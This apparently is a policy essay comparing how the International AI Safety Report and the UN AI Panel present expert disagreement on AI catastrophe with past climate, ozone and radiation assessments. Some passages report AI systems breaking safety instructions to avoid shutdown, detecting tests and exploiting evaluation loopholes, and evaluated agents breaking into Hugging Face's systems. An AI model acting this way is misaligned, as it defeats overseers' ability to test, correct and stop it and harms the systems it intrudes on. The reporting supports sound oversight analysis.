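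In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor 2025), a joint statement by people who had written opposing accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI transforms the world within years, while *AI as Normal Technology* describes gradual change. The statement reports that the two sides' near-term expectations and policy priorities overlap substantially, although their long-term views remain fundamentally opposed. Both sides chose to look for common ground, so their success is little evidence of how often others would find it. But it suggests that experts can agree on some next steps without first settling the probability of disaster.

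For both groups of participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. If that is typical, an assessment of what experts believe will also influence what they believe, and a panel that overstates agreement could help create agreement for the wrong reasons.

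## How have the existing reports handled disagreement about catastrophe?

Between May 2024 and July 2026 the two bodies published four main reports: an interim and two full editions of the Safety Report, and the UN Panel's preliminary report. All four told governments that AI might cause a catastrophe, without committing to a probability. The Safety Report describes how expert opinion divides on the question. The UN Panel's report mostly states what its members could agree on, so readers learn little about where they differ.

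### Who writes, who can object and who decides

As chair of the Safety Report, Bengio has the final say, though the experts whom governments nominate may attach a differing view. Nominees need not be diplomats. Australia's nominee for the February 2026 edition was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, and several Australian companies and civil society groups also contributed.

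Ireland used the right to dissent at the first opportunity, in the interim report of May 2024, where its representative objected that the tone was too negative. In the representative's view, readers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and policymakers might then take less notice. The objection was to the report's likely effect on readers rather than to any particular finding. Of about thirty nominees, only Ireland's recorded this objection; the others either disagreed with it or didn't mind the tone enough to put it in writing.

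The UN Panel works more like a committee. Its 40 members divided themselves among seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to child safety, and everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. Each group had a volunteer facilitator with no extra say. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions about wording. Three staff members of United Nations University helped draft and edit, and answered to the Panel on matters of substance.

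Bengio explained how the Panel handles objections when he and Ressa briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. According to the automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the members had discussed at a retreat in Madrid what would happen if one of them disagreed with a conclusion strongly enough to hold up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and either sign off or refuse. A refusal would appear at the end of the report but would not stop publication, and in the end no member refused.

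A member's signature is limited evidence of agreement, because refusing to sign is a drastic step. A member who accepted most of the report but found the passage on loss of control too strong or too weak would probably sign anyway. Ireland, by contrast, could make a mild complaint about tone without dissociating itself from the whole report. Ressa told the Assembly that UN Panel members can also state during drafting that they cannot support a particular wording, and that "dissent stays visible". Other members may have seen such dissent, but the published report contains no dissenting note.

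At the same briefing, before the report came out, the European Union asked how the Panel would settle genuine scientific disagreements and how the report would reflect them. The United Kingdom asked much the same. Bengio replied that the members listened to each other, sought consensus and sometimes agreed to disagree. He said this could mean writing about what "a sufficient majority" agreed on, but he didn't say how large that majority had to be.

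In its published report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI addresses disagreement in general terms only in the "broad consensus" disclaimer, where it also calls its members' agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". Readers can infer that some members object to something, but not who they are or whether they disagree about extinction, crop forecasts or something else.

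### Loss of control and biological weapons in the Safety Report

Claims about catastrophe can be observations, extrapolations from those observations, or admissions that nobody knows, and the three are easy to confuse. The successive editions of the Safety Report illustrate the difference well, because the observations changed a good deal in two years while the central uncertainty remained.

The 2024 interim report said that experts disagreed about how plausible loss-of-control scenarios were, when they might occur and how hard they would be to prevent. The January 2025 edition was more specific, reporting that experts agreed existing systems were not capable enough to cause loss of control but disagreed about the next several years. Some considered it implausible in that period and some considered it likely. Others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the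 consequences would be so severe.

A minister can learn from that account that the experts are split and roughly how, but not how many hold each view. The "some" who think loss of control is likely might be half the field or a handful of people, and a government would want to respond differently in each case.

The 2026 report again concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control, but added that the relevant abilities were improving. For example, models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. These are observations, but using them to predict a future loss of control is extrapolation. They also weaken the conclusion about current systems, because it depends on tests that a model may recognise as tests.

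The passages on biological weapons changed more. The 2024 report found no strong evidence that existing systems helped an attacker obtain a pathogen more easily than an internet search would, but it said larger future threats were hard to rule out. The January 2025 report cited experiments in which an AI system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than experts with internet access did. It cautioned that making such a weapon still took considerable resources and skill, and that much of the relevant research was classified. By February 2026, several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

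The companies added the safeguards because they could not tell how dangerous the models were. Treating the safeguards as proof of danger, or the lack of an attack as proof of safety, goes beyond what anybody had established.

The Safety Report has more room for such distinctions than the UN Panel's report had. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, has 220 pages and 1,451 references, and nearly all of it is about risks from general-purpose AI. Bengio also led a "Key Update" on capability advances in October 2025, between the two full editions. The UN Panel's report covered farming, schools, jobs, languages, human rights and much else in 58 pages with 386 references, so it gave catastrophe only a few paragraphs.

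### The same subjects in the UN Panel's report

The table sorts the main passages from the preliminary report into the three kinds. The labels are not the Panel's own.

| Subject | What the Panel wrote | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe in general | The gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | Extrapolated |
| Loss of control | "evidence is accumulating of cases where they already violate them" (AI agents and their instructions) | Observed |
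| Loss of control | In laboratory tests, AI systems broke their safety instructions "to avoid being shut down" | Observed, in laboratories |
| Loss of control | "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking" | Admitted ignorance |
| Loss of control | As AI systems gain agency, the risk that people lose control of them "grows significantly" | Extrapolated |
| Biological misuse | AI "is progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents | Observed, in studies |
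| Biological misuse | The extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to deliberate pandemics, "remain poorly understood" | Admitted ignorance |

The biological passage is the best of these. In one sentence, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says what studies have found and what they leave open, and it includes that sentence in a list of areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". A health ministry could use the passage to decide what research to fund.

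The Panel is less careful in its main paragraph on loss of control, which is three sentences long. It asserts that the risk grows significantly as systems gain agency, in the same tone it uses for measured results. It cites no studies there, though it does in most of the neighbouring paragraphs. The claim may well be right, but it is a prediction, and sceptics who think people can always switch off a misbehaving system would dispute it.

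Loss of control is also missing from the Panel's list of seven evidence gaps, which includes the labour market, the environment and the AI supply chain. The Panel calls these gaps examples, and elsewhere it describes keeping AI agents controllable as an unsolved problem. But a government official who read only the list would not learn that scientists disagree about whether AI could permanently escape human control.

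The report's treatment of future progress has a similar weakness. According to UN Transcripts, Bengio told journalists at the launch on 1 July that the report "really hammers" the uncertainty of AI's future development. He explained that some researchers think progress has reached a plateau, others expect the exponential trend to continue, and governments should prepare for either. The report explains this less well than he did. Its list of possible trajectories runs in a single sequence from larger models through networks of agents to self-improving ones. The Panel mentions shortages of energy and data along the way, but the list includes no trajectory in which progress stalls. Forecasters' estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to advance, so the list leaves out one of the main reasons experts disagree.

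The Panel describes disagreement about economics and elections but offers nothing comparable on catastrophe. On economics, it reports that forecasts "span an order of magnitude". It contrasts conservative estimates, in which AI adds less than 1% to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years, with a full-automation scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold and wages fall sharply. It also cites a survey on how far economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree, and why. On elections, it notes that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference and that others contest this. On catastrophe, it gives neither a range of estimates nor a sceptical view of loss of control.

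### How forty people can sign the same sentence

The word "may" makes agreement on catastrophe fairly easy. Suppose one member of the Panel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%. Both can sign a sentence that says the present course "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" without changing their estimates, because it only implies that the chance is above zero, or high enough to be worth mentioning. Most surveyed researchers would agree with at least that much.

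In the press release for the launch, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quoted Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is even easier to accept, because it is about the limits of science. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very improbable can still agree, since science can't offer guarantees about most new technologies.

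The two members' private estimates have very different implications for a government. A treaty that cut the chance of catastrophe by a tenth would remove 0.01 percentage points of risk on the first member's estimate and 2 points on the second's, which is 200 times as much. The sentence that both members signed doesn't help a finance ministry weigh the treaty against vaccines or flood defences.

The sentence still has some value, particularly for states with no AI experts of their own. A government that had assumed in its planning that catastrophe was science fiction now knows that 40 experts of many nationalities, including Americans, Chinese and a Russian, were unwilling to say so. That gives it a reason to look further, and makes the subject harder for other governments to dismiss in a negotiation.

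Bengio told the General Assembly that governments facing the evidence dilemma should let the size of the stakes guide them. This argument works for cheap precautions, which are worth taking across a wide range of probabilities. It is less helpful for expensive ones, where a government must know whether the probability is closer to one in five or one in a thousand.

The Panel's findings about safeguards are more useful, and members could agree on them in substance. The Panel reports that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and that government experts depend mainly on the test results developers choose to share. These findings give a regulator reason to want independent testing whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 20%.

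### Did the UN Panel smooth its disagreements over?

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel has a mandate to document disagreement but instead presented "a smoothed broad consensus" (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They write that disagreement is to be expected among forty experts from different disciplines and regions, and is not "a defect to be managed away". The critics don't object to having a panel, and Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

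Most of their article concerns the Panel's independence and funding, but three of their proposals deal with disagreement. They want the Panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, including its threshold for consensus and how it treats minority positions. They also want it to keep records of its deliberations, with meeting summaries and replies to outside experts. Where there is no consensus, they want it to set out the competing scientific views and the basis for each.

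Tucker and colleagues overstate one piece of their evidence. They quote the Panel's disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members objected to at least one point. The Panel actually wrote that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", which could be true even if all 40 endorsed every point.

The best defence of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that it had little time. It released its *Preliminary Report* about three months after its first meeting, having met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Ressa said the members wrote the text in about a month and a half. They called it preliminary and promised to consult outside experts more widely. The Panel says on the report's web page that its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. It would be unreasonable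 to expect a new committee to give a full account of every dispute in so short a time.

Haste explains why the report is thin, but not why it gave several sentences to disagreement about productivity and none to disagreement about loss of control. One sentence would have been enough, and a suitable one already existed in the Safety Report, which described the split among experts in January 2025. Bengio chaired that report, and Ressa told the General Assembly that the Panel had relied on its synthesis of AI's risks. On the narrow question of catastrophe, the charge is mostly right. The published documents don't settle whether anyone deliberately removed a disagreement. The members may have found the cautious sentences easy to accept and moved on to something harder.

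Ressa's description of the process supports the critics in one respect. She told the Assembly that "consensus has a cost" because when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She said governments should therefore read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". At the launch she called its contents "the minimum we all agree on".

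Ressa's advice to read the text as a floor would be correct if every member fully accepted it, because the text would then match the views of its least worried member, and nearly everyone else would be more worried. A text built towards the centre would be too alarming for some members and too mild for others. Bengio's "sufficient majority", together with the rule that nobody has a veto, suggests something closer to the centre. A government would want to know which it is, because it should assume that the experts are privately more worried than they wrote only if the text is a floor. A few recorded dissents would have shown whether it was.

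Ressa implies that agreement made the report milder than many members would like, while Tucker and colleagues think it gives catastrophic risk too much prominence. Both could be right, because a report can discuss a risk too prominently and still describe it too mildly.

Their objection about evidence is stronger. The Panel warns that developers design most safety evaluations themselves, but it rests much of its case about rapid progress on figures from developers and organisations close to them. Its account of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, draws partly on Anthropic's own publications. Anyone who suspects AI companies of exaggerating the power of their products will discount these figures, which may be accurate, and the Panel does not explain how it allowed for possible exaggeration. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe stems from this disagreement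 about whom to believe.

Another critic objects to the Panel's definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares this with earlier OECD and EU definitions and argues that the people who design and train AI have gradually dropped out of view. On this reading, the Panel's attempt at neutrality is itself political. This matters for catastrophe because "AI escapes control" and "a company releases a system it can't control" can describe the same event but suggest different remedies. Salvaggio is persuasive about the definition but less so about the rest of the report, where the Panel discusses at length how few companies build the most advanced models and how much safety depends on their goodwill.

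### What members said and published in September 2026

The Panel returned to loss of control much sooner than it had planned. In July, its list of likely subjects for thematic briefs included the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not loss of control. Then, over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Panel released its first brief, about this incident, on 21 September.

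The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), offers two readings of what happened. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. The more serious one is that agents trained with today's methods may form their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. A sceptic could accept the first reading and reject the second. By printing both, the Panel gave readers a better idea of what is in dispute than it had in July.

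The brief also separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. It "does not predict severe loss of control", according to the press release, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable. This is a clear way to report ignorance because it supports neither of the conclusions that people tend to draw from it. The press release is less restrained where the Panel declares that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a large claim to base mainly on one incident, even with the wider research that the brief reviews.

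The brief and the Safety Report define loss of control differently. In the Safety Report, it means that there is no clear path to regaining control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the term for any situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. An agent that evades its operators for a weekend could meet the Panel's definition but not the Safety Report's. So the Safety Report's conclusion in February 2026 that current systems could not cause a loss of control doesn't contradict the Panel's finding in September that people may be unable to keep agents reliably under control today. Bengio helps to lead both bodies, and a newspaper could easily present the two findings as a reversal or as a dispute between the bodies.

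On the day the brief came out, three members of the Panel spoke at an event in New York. An AFP journalist asked about recent industry warnings, including Jacob Coxon's statement that the people building AI think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) carries AFP's account of the answers. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, said that scientists should work out what they know and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people talk about AI risk as if either everyone will die or it hardly matters, when the truth is "far more nuanced".

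Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from that knowledge, and said that experts disagree about the extrapolations. He also warned against trying to win the argument by shouting, since "someone else can also shout very loudly". He wanted a rational global discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

The three disagreed less than the headline suggests. AFP does not report that any of them called a catastrophe impossible or gave a probability for one. Barral worried about fear and Bengio about losing track of what the evidence supports, and those positions are compatible. Ressa's own language had been strong in July, when the launch press release quoted her warning that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. As with Ireland's dissent two years earlier, the public disagreement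 was about tone. Experts may find tone the easiest thing to disagree about publicly, because they can object to someone's rhetoric without revealing their own estimate of the danger.

The Panel has since turned to less contentious subjects. The UN Innovation Network's page *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, posted in November, describes a brief on what countries need to benefit from AI. It mentions safety mainly to note that users can bypass some models' protections more easily in languages with little training data. If the 2027 report applies Bengio's distinction to loss of control, it will need to identify which of its claims are extrapolated and which experts reject them.

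## Did climate, ozone and radiation bodies start with consensus?

Governments created scientific bodies on climate and radiation while experts still disagreed about much of what those bodies would study. They also signed treaties on climate, ozone and nuclear tests before some central disputes had ended. Before governments acted, experts had usually agreed that a danger was plausible and on how it would work, but seldom that the harm had begun. So this history doesn't quite refute the claim by Pouget and colleagues that shared scientific understanding was a precondition for progress in such fields.

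### Climate

In 1980 an international group of scientists met in Villach, Austria, to discuss carbon dioxide and the climate. Few people saw the results. According to the International Science Council, Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who chaired the meeting, decided with colleagues on the train home that the subject needed a bigger and more international study.

Experts from 29 countries discussed that study at a second Villach meeting in 1985. The American Institute of Physics, in its history of climate science, describes the outcome as a firm consensus that greenhouse gases could warm the Earth by several degrees, with grave consequences. The participants were particularly alarmed by a new calculation that methane and other industrial gases could together have about as much effect as carbon dioxide, so the changes scientists had expected in a century would come within their own lifetimes.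 They suggested that governments consider a global convention.

Climate best fits the idea that consensus comes first, since the IPCC was founded in 1988, after scientists had reached agreement at the Villach meeting. But some of the IPCC's founders wanted to restrain those scientists. The meeting's sponsors then set up a small advisory group, whose workshops soon proposed limits on warming. Officials in the Reagan administration feared what independent scientists might say next and pressed for a panel that governments controlled.

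Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator on ozone, had recommended an international assessment body in the summer of 1987 because he thought findings would be more credible if they came from a larger and more diverse group. He told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005) that some officials who usually opposed environmental measures supported him because they expected governments to gain more control over the science.

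The IPCC's first report, in 1990, was heavily hedged. The panel concluded that the world had warmed, but conceded that natural processes might explain much of the warming. It expected to need another decade before it could confidently blame the greenhouse effect. It thought the world might be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5°C warmer by the middle of the 21st century.

Several researchers surveyed climate experts in the early 1990s and found their views less settled than the IPCC's report. Most respondents thought significant warming was likely, but the majority rated their certainty near the middle of a one-to-ten scale. Perhaps one in ten was fairly confident there would be no warming. About two thirds still thought the evidence justified starting on policies to reduce the danger as a precaution.

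Most surveyed AI researchers likewise favour more safety research as a precaution. An important difference is that most of them think the catastrophe they are being asked to prepare for probably won't happen, whereas the climate experts were unsure about climate change but thought it probably would.

More than 150 states signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Experts had not yet agreed on whether people had caused the warming observed so far, or on how much more to expect. The signatories promised to work towards preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but they didn't define "dangerous" or accept binding limits on emissions. The IPCC did not conclude until 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article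 on the OECD's AI policy site, treats that sentence as a milestone.

Weak scientific agreement may partly explain why the climate treaty was weak. Binding targets for rich countries arrived with the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, after the 1995 finding, which gives some support to the view that consensus must come first. But the American Institute of Physics gives at least as much weight to economic interests. When 66 countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands in 1989, the United States refused any deadline for restraining emissions, and Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union followed. A historian of the 1992 negotiations credits the IPCC's cautious first report with making it harder for the United States to argue that uncertainty called for delay.

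Agreement was not enough to bring emissions down either. A 1988 conference in Toronto, attended mostly by scientists, called for a cut of about 20% by 2005, but by then emissions had risen by more than a third.

### Ozone

Governments signed their first treaty on ozone loss 11 years after chemists proposed the theory behind it. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were too stable to break down in the lower atmosphere. They would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. One chlorine atom could destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removed it, and a thinner ozone layer would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground.

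Twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, the convention committed them to research, cooperation and monitoring but did not control CFCs. Scientists at the time still disagreed about how much ozone CFCs would destroy, and nobody had shown that any loss had begun. British scientists reported the "ozone hole" over Antarctica soon after the signing.

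The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 went much further. Its parties agreed to freeze CFC consumption, then cut it to 80% of the 1986 level by 1994 and to half by 1999. *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, a talk Albritton gave in the months after the signing, explains what scientists had told the negotiators. Albritton, who worked for NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, distinguished sharply between theory and observation.

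Theory supported some strong predictions. Atmospheric models projected that if emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% a year, about 10% of the ozone overhead would disappear in less than 75 years. Freezing emissions would keep the average loss to about 2% or less, but the loss could still reach 7% at 60 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Oslo. Most of these chemicals stay in the air for about a century, so a limited cut made immediately would do more good in the long run than a drastic cut made later. The evidence dilemma was unusually tractable here because scientists could estimate the harm from waiting.

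But Albritton reports "no scientific consensus" about what the ozone measurements meant. Ground instruments had recorded a fall of about 4% in total ozone during the 1980s, and a satellite had recorded a fall of about 13% high in the atmosphere at high latitudes. One group of scientists thought the data broadly fitted the theory. Another pointed out that the satellite's sensors drifted, that dust from a volcanic eruption in 1982 could distort some of the ground readings, and that six or seven years was too short to establish a trend. Scientists were also still debating the cause of the Antarctic hole. The negotiators therefore used neither the hole nor the disputed measurements to justify the treaty.

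Benedick told the Senate that the case for controls rested on "unproven scientific theories" and that the models gave different and sometimes contradictory answers each time scientists refined them. By his account, the few available measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level even showed a decrease.

Proof of the ozone losses and their cause came six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed. NASA and its partners had formed the Ozone Trends Panel, with more than 100 scientists, in October 1986 to check whether the reported losses were real. In March 1988 the panel announced that ozone over the populated regions of the northern hemisphere had declined between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs and related chemicals were to blame for both the decline and the ozone hole.

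The treaty's designers expected the science to change. According to NOAA, the Protocol requires its parties to base later decisions on expert assessments, and experts reviewed the science in 1988, 1989, 1991 and 1994. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from eight to more than 90. If the Trends Panel had found that the ozone losses were an instrument error, governments could have used the same reviews to relax the controls.

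Yet Benedick also testified that international scientific consensus was "essential", and that a political solution first required an accepted body of data and analysis. His two statements are compatible because the negotiators had an agreed account of the chemistry and of what the models projected, but no agreement on whether the damage had started. The agreed account came from a joint assessment of nearly 1,100 pages, on which about 150 scientists from several countries had spent more than a year. The Montreal Protocol is a good precedent for acting before there is proof of harm, but a much weaker one for acting on a theory that many of the relevant experts reject.

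The agreed models also underestimated ozone loss. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level with no visible effect on ozone, but once it reached about two parts per billion, ozone began to collapse every spring. None of the models had predicted this. American and Japanese satellites had missed the collapse because their computers rejected readings so far outside the expected range.

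### Radiation

Of the three fields, radiation is the hardest to reconcile with a rule that consensus comes first, because its central dispute has lasted about seventy years. The General Assembly created the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in December 1955. According to the UN Information Service's *United Nations Scientific Body still Tracks Radiation 50 Years on* (2006), scientists had been warning their governments about fallout from nuclear tests. Everyone accepted that large doses of radiation cause disease, but the effects of very small doses were in dispute.

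Under the linear no-threshold assumption, harm is proportional to dose, down to zero. The alternative is that doses below some threshold do no harm. The choice mattered a great deal because fallout exposed the whole world to small doses. Suppose that, under the linear assumption, fallout added a one-in-a-million risk of fatal cancer for each of three billion people, roughly the population at the time. It would then cause 3,000 deaths, or none if there were a threshold above those doses.

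UNSCEAR's experts worked out how to calculate radiation's effects without first deciding whether there is a threshold dose below which it does no harm. In July 1958 the secretariat and a group of the experts released a working paper, the United Nations' *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), which covers both cases. If there is no threshold, the number of people eventually affected is the population multiplied by the dose and by a constant, regardless of when the exposure occurs. If there is a threshold, timing matters because the calculation depends on whether the combined exposure ever exceeds it. The Committee did not have time to study and accept the paper, but made it available to other scientists.

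Even under the linear assumption, estimates of harm were very uncertain. For genetic harm, the constant depended on two poorly known quantities: the share of births that natural mutations already affected (1% to 4%) and the dose that would double that share (10 to 100 rem, an older unit of dose). Together, these ranges put the constant between about 43 and 1,710 affected people per million for each rem, a forty-fold difference.

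The Committee's findings were vague, but they had political force. Before its first report came out in 1958, the American ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, warned Washington about it in the State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*. The draft estimated that, on the most pessimistic assumptions, continued testing would cause between 2,000 and 30,000 cases of leukaemia a year. Lodge expected the report to strengthen opposition to the tests. He doubted that stressing the uncertainty would help, because critics would answer that "any error must be on safe side".

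When the General Assembly discussed the report that December, several delegations quoted its warning that any estimates were tentative, with wide margins of uncertainty. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1011th Meeting* (1958) records that the Soviet delegate nevertheless said continued testing could cause 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within a generation. The Soviet Union had also wanted the Committee that wrote the report to call more forthrightly for an end to testing. Sweden's delegate, Rolf Sievert, the physicist after whom the modern unit of radiation dose is named, said this disagreement was about what the Committee's mandate allowed it to say, and that its members had adopted the scientific parts unanimously. In the same speech he mentioned new research that cast doubt on the linear assumption for genetic mutations.

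UNSCEAR's members could be unanimous because they agreed on how little they knew. The low-dose question was still open in 1963, but that didn't stop the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They had many other reasons to sign, so UNSCEAR may not deserve much of the credit.

The question may never have a direct answer. In 1994 UNSCEAR reported that studies of exposed populations can't detect statistically significant effects at low doses. In the early 2000s, Physics Today's *UNSCEAR back on the job* described the Committee's growing reservations about adding up tiny doses over whole populations and future generations, a practice that depends on the linear assumption. In its most recent review of the biology, the Committee still found good reason to use a model without a threshold. A funding shortage around 2002 did UNSCEAR more visible harm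 than the scientific dispute, and the General Assembly had to press for the money to be restored.

Other organisations set safety standards using UNSCEAR's assessments. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) argue that this separation protected UNSCEAR's credibility. It also let regulators adopt a cautious working assumption without asking the scientists to certify it as true.

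Here is what experts agreed on, and what they didn't, when governments signed in each field.

| Treaty | Broadly agreed among experts | Still in dispute | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Large doses cause disease, and testing had spread fallout worldwide | Whether very small doses do proportionate harm | The dispute continues |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | CFCs could destroy ozone | How much they would destroy, and whether any loss had begun | Scientists found the Antarctic hole |
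| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Continued growth in emissions would probably cause substantial losses | Whether the measured losses were real, and what caused the hole | The Ozone Trends Panel settled both in 1988 |
| Climate convention, 1992 | Significant warming was likely | How much to expect, and whether people had caused the warming so far | The IPCC reported a human influence in 1995 |

### An assessment that disagreement weakened

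The bodies in the table are a biased sample, because people remember them partly for their success. The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) is less famous, and it went badly. It grew out of talks at the World Bank about genetically modified crops. About 400 experts took part, with a structure like the IPCC's. It cost about $12 million, or about $25 million including unpaid time and travel, and ended with a meeting in Johannesburg in April 2008.

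According to IAASTD's *Statement by Governments on Executive Summary*, 58 countries approved the summary of the main findings, while Australia, Canada and the United States did not fully approve it. Britain approved it only some months after the meeting (Ishii-Eiteman and Li Ching, 2008, *The IAASTD Report*). The biotechnology company Syngenta and the industry association CropLife had already withdrawn.

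The three governments gave their reasons in IAASTD's *Reservations on Executive Summary*. Australia said the range of views was too wide for it to agree with every assertion and option. Canada wanted "more substantial, balanced and objective analysis" of a number of points. The United States had substantive concerns about each report, would not endorse them without qualification, and asked for changes to particular sentences, including one on the benefits of opening agricultural markets. All three still called the work a useful or valuable contribution.

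None of these general statements mentions genetically modified crops. Global Agriculture's *About the IAASTD Report*, written by supporters of the assessment, attributes the companies' withdrawal and the governments' refusal mainly to the assessment's criticism of genetic engineering and industrial farming. That is plausible given how the project began, but it is an opponent's view of their motives. A CropLife spokesperson complained that the drafts lacked industry's perspective.

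In 2010 the World Bank's evaluation unit rated the outcome of an international assessment of agricultural science "moderately unsatisfactory". Its review, *International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science, and Technology for Development* (2010), reports that the experts never agreed on genetically modified crops or the potential of organic farming, and that readers received conflicting messages. The reviewers found that the assessment had at best a modest influence on international policy and a negligible effect within countries. They were not entirely neutral, since the Bank had convened and helped to pay for the project, and they thought its experts had undervalued new technology. An earlier outside evaluation had rated the outcome satisfactory.

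The project also had problems besides disagreement. One participant called the drafting "a battle for control of the pen". In a survey, 46% of respondents from agricultural research centres and technical bodies rated the selection of authors below average, compared with 8% of those from non-governmental organisations. The project closed as soon as it had published its reports, with little provision for follow-up. A deal with the publisher kept the reports off the web for the first six months.

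More research on safety would probably not have rescued it. According to Velasco and colleagues, decades of studies have converged on the view that approved genetically modified crops are no riskier to health than ordinary ones, and people now argue mostly about ethics, economics and governance. *The politics of global assessments* (Scoones, 2009) drew on about 30 interviews with participants and found that disputes over crops and computer scenarios concealed deeper conflicts about values. Scoones wanted future assessments to discuss those conflicts openly. The World Bank's reviewers viewed the technology differently but reached much the same conclusion, recommending that such assessments state the main disputes, the rival readings of the evidence and the politics behind them. In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues asked the UN Panel for something similar.

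### How AI differs

In 1987 a sceptic and a believer could apply the same chemistry to the same CFC emissions and compare the results. AI researchers can't make a similar comparison. According to the OECD article, the field has no widely accepted method of long-term forecasting, so people rely on surveys of experts, many of whom doubt the theory of catastrophe itself as well as its timing. This is the most serious obstacle to using the Montreal Protocol as a model for AI.

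The older fields also had something to measure. Scientists could track chlorine in parts per billion, carbon dioxide in parts per million and radiation dose in rem, and governments could write limits in tonnes. Researchers can score what an AI system can do, but there is no unit for how likely it is to escape control. The AI dispute also concerns harm that would be unmistakable, so a wrong guess would do far more damage than in the radiation dispute, which concerns harm too small to detect.

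Companies hold much of the evidence. According to the OECD article, industry produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and universities produced 15. By 2022 more than 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry, and fewer than 20% stayed in academia, down from 42% in 2011. Pouget and colleagues add that important research often appears without peer review because the field moves quickly, and that an assessment body would have to vet its sources itself.

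The older fields also had secrecy and self-interest, so the contrast is easy to exaggerate. India complained in 1958 that UNSCEAR had received no information from a large part of the world. During the ozone talks, Benedick's team came across an official European Community instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC manufacturer. But NASA could measure chlorine from a balloon or an aircraft without a manufacturer's permission, whereas an outside scientist needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased AI model.

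Time is the other large difference. Ten years passed between the second Villach meeting and the finding of a discernible human influence on climate, and an IPCC assessment takes five to seven years. Agreement about AI can go out of date almost as soon as experts reach it, because companies may have already replaced the systems it covers.

Velasco and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from this instability. They note that experts have no consensus on what AI is or what effect it can have, and warn that policies made without one are liable to be scrapped and rewritten. That is a real burden, particularly for companies and poorer governments that have to keep adapting. But the parties to the Montreal Protocol deliberately rewrote it many times, and it is probably the most successful environmental treaty.

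### What carries over to AI

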